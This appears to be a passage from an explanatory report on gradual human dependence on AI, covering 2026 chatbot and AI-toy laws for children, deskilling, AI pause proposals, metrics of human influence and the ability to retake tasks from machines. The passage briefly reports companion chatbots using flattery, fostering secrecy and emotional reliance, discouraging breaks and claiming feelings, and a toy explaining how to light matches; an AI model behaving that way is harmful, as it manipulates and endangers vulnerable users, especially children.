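| California, companion chatbots | Signed 10 September 2026; main duties start 1 July 2027 | Limits under-18s to one hour a session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings |
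| California, toys | Signed 10 September 2026; starts 1 January 2027 and ends 1 January 2031 | Bans the sale and manufacture of toys for under-16s that contain a companion chatbot |
| New York, companion chatbots | Signed 28 October 2026; starts 1 January 2027 | Bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature for under-18s |
| China, human-like AI services | In force since 15 July 2026 | Requires reminders after two hours of continuous use and warnings to dependent users, including adults |
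| EU, AI Act | Ban in force since February 2025 | Forbids AI that exploits people's age or other vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm |

California's chatbot law is the most detailed. It is named Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to turn off push notifications and most memory of past conversations by default. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to have feelings, expressing romantic interest in a child, discouraging breaks or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. These rules cover several tactics that De Freitas found in companion apps. A company that can't establish a user's age must apply the main protections to everybody.

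The time limit applies to each company separately, so a child who uses chatbots from three companies could spend six hours a day with them. A 2025 law already requires companies to remind users they know to be children to take a break at least every three hours, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). But Adam's Law deletes that requirement without setting a later date for the change, so the reminder should lapse on 1 January 2027, six months before the new limits begin. Trade groups told the committee that the new duties were too burdensome, especially for start-ups. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026).

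Belsky (2026) notes in *When a toy becomes a friend* that the toy ban hasn't started yet. Senator Steve Padilla's office says the ban will give lawmakers four years to update safety standards. Hinduja (2026), in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, replies that researchers know very little about how children use these toys, and that a ban will keep it that way until 2031. He points out that publicity led the maker of Kumma, the bear that explained how to light matches, to withdraw it and carry out a safety audit. This is a fair argument for more testing, but researchers can still study families in other states, and Californian children would give them a useful comparison. The law's narrow definitions are a more serious limitation than its critics' objections. It covers only physical products for play (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026), so a child can still have the same conversation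 with an app on a tablet.

New York's ban on unsafe chatbot behaviour with children covers flattery, encouraging secrecy and suggesting that the chatbot has a real relationship with the child. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) quotes a policy analyst who asks where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The federal government could also obstruct such laws, since President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI.

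China's rules are closer to the concern about whole societies because they cover adults. 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) reports that companies may not aim to replace social contact or induce dependence. China also bans virtual relatives and romantic partners for minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Even before they took effect, the rules led ByteDance and Alibaba to withdraw companions that users had created, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). Education and work assistants are exempt if they don't offer continuing emotional interaction, so a machine tutor could still take over much of a child's day.

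Nobody knows yet whether any of these rules will change how children spend their time, but the evidence from an earlier Chinese rule is discouraging. In 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues examined records of billions of hours of play and found no sign that heavy gaming fell, though the records did not show which players were children. Rules about design, such as limits on manipulative chatbots, may work better than time limits, because a child can get around a time limit by borrowing a parent's account but can't easily change how a chatbot behaves.

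### Keeping skills in use

The simplest protection against deskilling is for people to keep doing some of the work themselves. Suppose the manager in the earlier example, who stopped checking purchase orders and lost the skill, had kept checking one order in 20. While the software was reliable, the checks would have cost the company about 21 cents an order more than they saved. Once the software got worse, a manager who had kept the skill would save the company $11 an order, after the cost of the checks. If checking one order in 20 is enough to keep the skill, it pays for itself when more than about 2 per cent of orders are handled while the software is in this worse state. The checks would also let the manager see when the software had started to fail.

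To preserve people's skills, practice has to include the thinking as well as the routine steps. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Pilots who rarely flew by hand could still control the plane well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position without the map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. A manager who only practises filling in order forms would likewise have trouble deciding what to order.

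Software can also be designed to leave part of the work to people. The tutor that gave Turkish pupils hints avoided the harm that the ordinary chatbot did, and a programming assistant could ask users to find an error before showing them the answer. Companies would have to accept slower work, and users might switch to a product that just gives answers. Schools and professional bodies could prevent such switching by testing people without AI, as long as employers still cared about the results.

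### Pauses and bans

A pause in AI development would give people time to set up funds, write laws and train their successors while they still had jobs and could strike. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the companies carried on. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Neither appeal had legal force, and by early December 2026 no country had enacted a general pause or ban.

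Opponents argue that a limit on large training runs would push researchers to find methods that need less computing power. As hardware improved, governments would have to police smaller and smaller computers to keep the limit working. Supporters reply that even one year of such a limit would help, and that governments should prepare early because agreement between countries could take about three years. Critch has suggested banning only AI research done entirely by AI, which would leave most uses of AI legal.

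A pause on training would also still allow companies to keep replacing people with the AI systems they already have, and parents to keep buying machine tutors. To slow this, a government would have to restrict the use of AI, and in Korinek and Suh's simulation a country that does so eventually forgoes nearly all the output it could have gained.

### Measuring human influence

People would find it easier to agree on remedies if they could see their influence falling. Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for tracking it in the economy, culture and politics. They don't say what levels would be dangerous, and they list finding tipping points among the open research questions. The last column of the table gives possible warning signs.

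| Proposed measure | Data in late 2026 | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | Official figures going back decades | A fall of five percentage points in five years, even if wages are rising |
| AI's share of output, counted separately from labour and other capital | No standard figure | It grows while people's total income stops growing |
| Major company decisions made mainly by AI, and AI spending without supervision | No regular count | Companies can't name a person who is able to reverse a decision |
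| Number and depth of relationships with AI | Occasional surveys | More people confide only in AI, and people spend less time together |
| Complexity of laws and AI's part in writing them | Length is easy to count, but AI's part is mostly undisclosed | Legislators can't explain a law without asking an AI |

The labour share is the most useful of these today, because it can fall before wages do. In Korinek and Suh's illustration, it starts at 100 per cent and has fallen to roughly 80 by the time wages peak. But it also moves for other reasons, such as recessions, so a small fall would be weak evidence.

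The cultural data are patchier. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20 per cent said they wanted to chat only with AI, not real people. The survey would be more informative if researchers repeated it every year. Kulveit and colleagues also want to know how much widely read material comes from AI. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI had produced about half of new articles on the web. But it found that people had written most of the articles in Google's search results, so what people read had changed much less than what websites published.

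Sharma and colleagues' study of conversations with Claude is the closest there is to a direct measure of people handing over their judgement to AI. Only Anthropic holds the data, so outsiders would need access to repeat the study.

### What people need to take a task back

To take a task back from machines, people need someone who can still do it or teach it. They also need a legal right to the equipment, a government that will act on their votes, and a physical way to stop the machine or work it by hand. Having most of these may not be enough. For example, a town could own its waterworks, employ engineers who understand them and vote to run them without AI, but still be unable to do so because the valves respond only to a foreign supplier's software.

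Rebuilding lost skills also takes time. Suppose a country once had 10,000 surgeons who could operate without machines and now has only 100, each of whom can train two more every five years. The number triples every five years, so the country needs about 21 years to get back to 10,000. If it had kept 1,000, it would need about 10. Patients would be safe if the machines kept working in the meantime, but not if they failed suddenly or their owner switched them off. A society that wants to be able to reverse its dependence should therefore keep more skilled people in the fields where it could last the shortest time without machines, such as water, food and emergency medicine.

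The US Navy has restored a skill after coming to depend on a machine. In the 2000s it phased out training in celestial navigation, in which sailors work out their position from the sun and stars, because satellite navigation was easier and far more precise. In 2015 the Naval Academy began teaching it again because it feared that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite system. The Navy could do this easily because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject, officers who had learned it were still serving, and the Navy owned its ships and could give the order.

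The Navy's ships still navigate by satellite, so the lessons provided only a backup. The first students received about three hours of them, too few to make anyone an expert. The lessons also cost almost nothing and took no business from anyone. A hospital that wanted surgeons to operate regularly without machines would have to pay for slower operations and perhaps accept worse results for some patients. A navy is used to paying for equipment and skills it hopes never to need, but a company may be unable to afford them if its competitors don't pay for them. The Navy also changed its mind after about a decade, while it still had people who remembered how to navigate without satellites.
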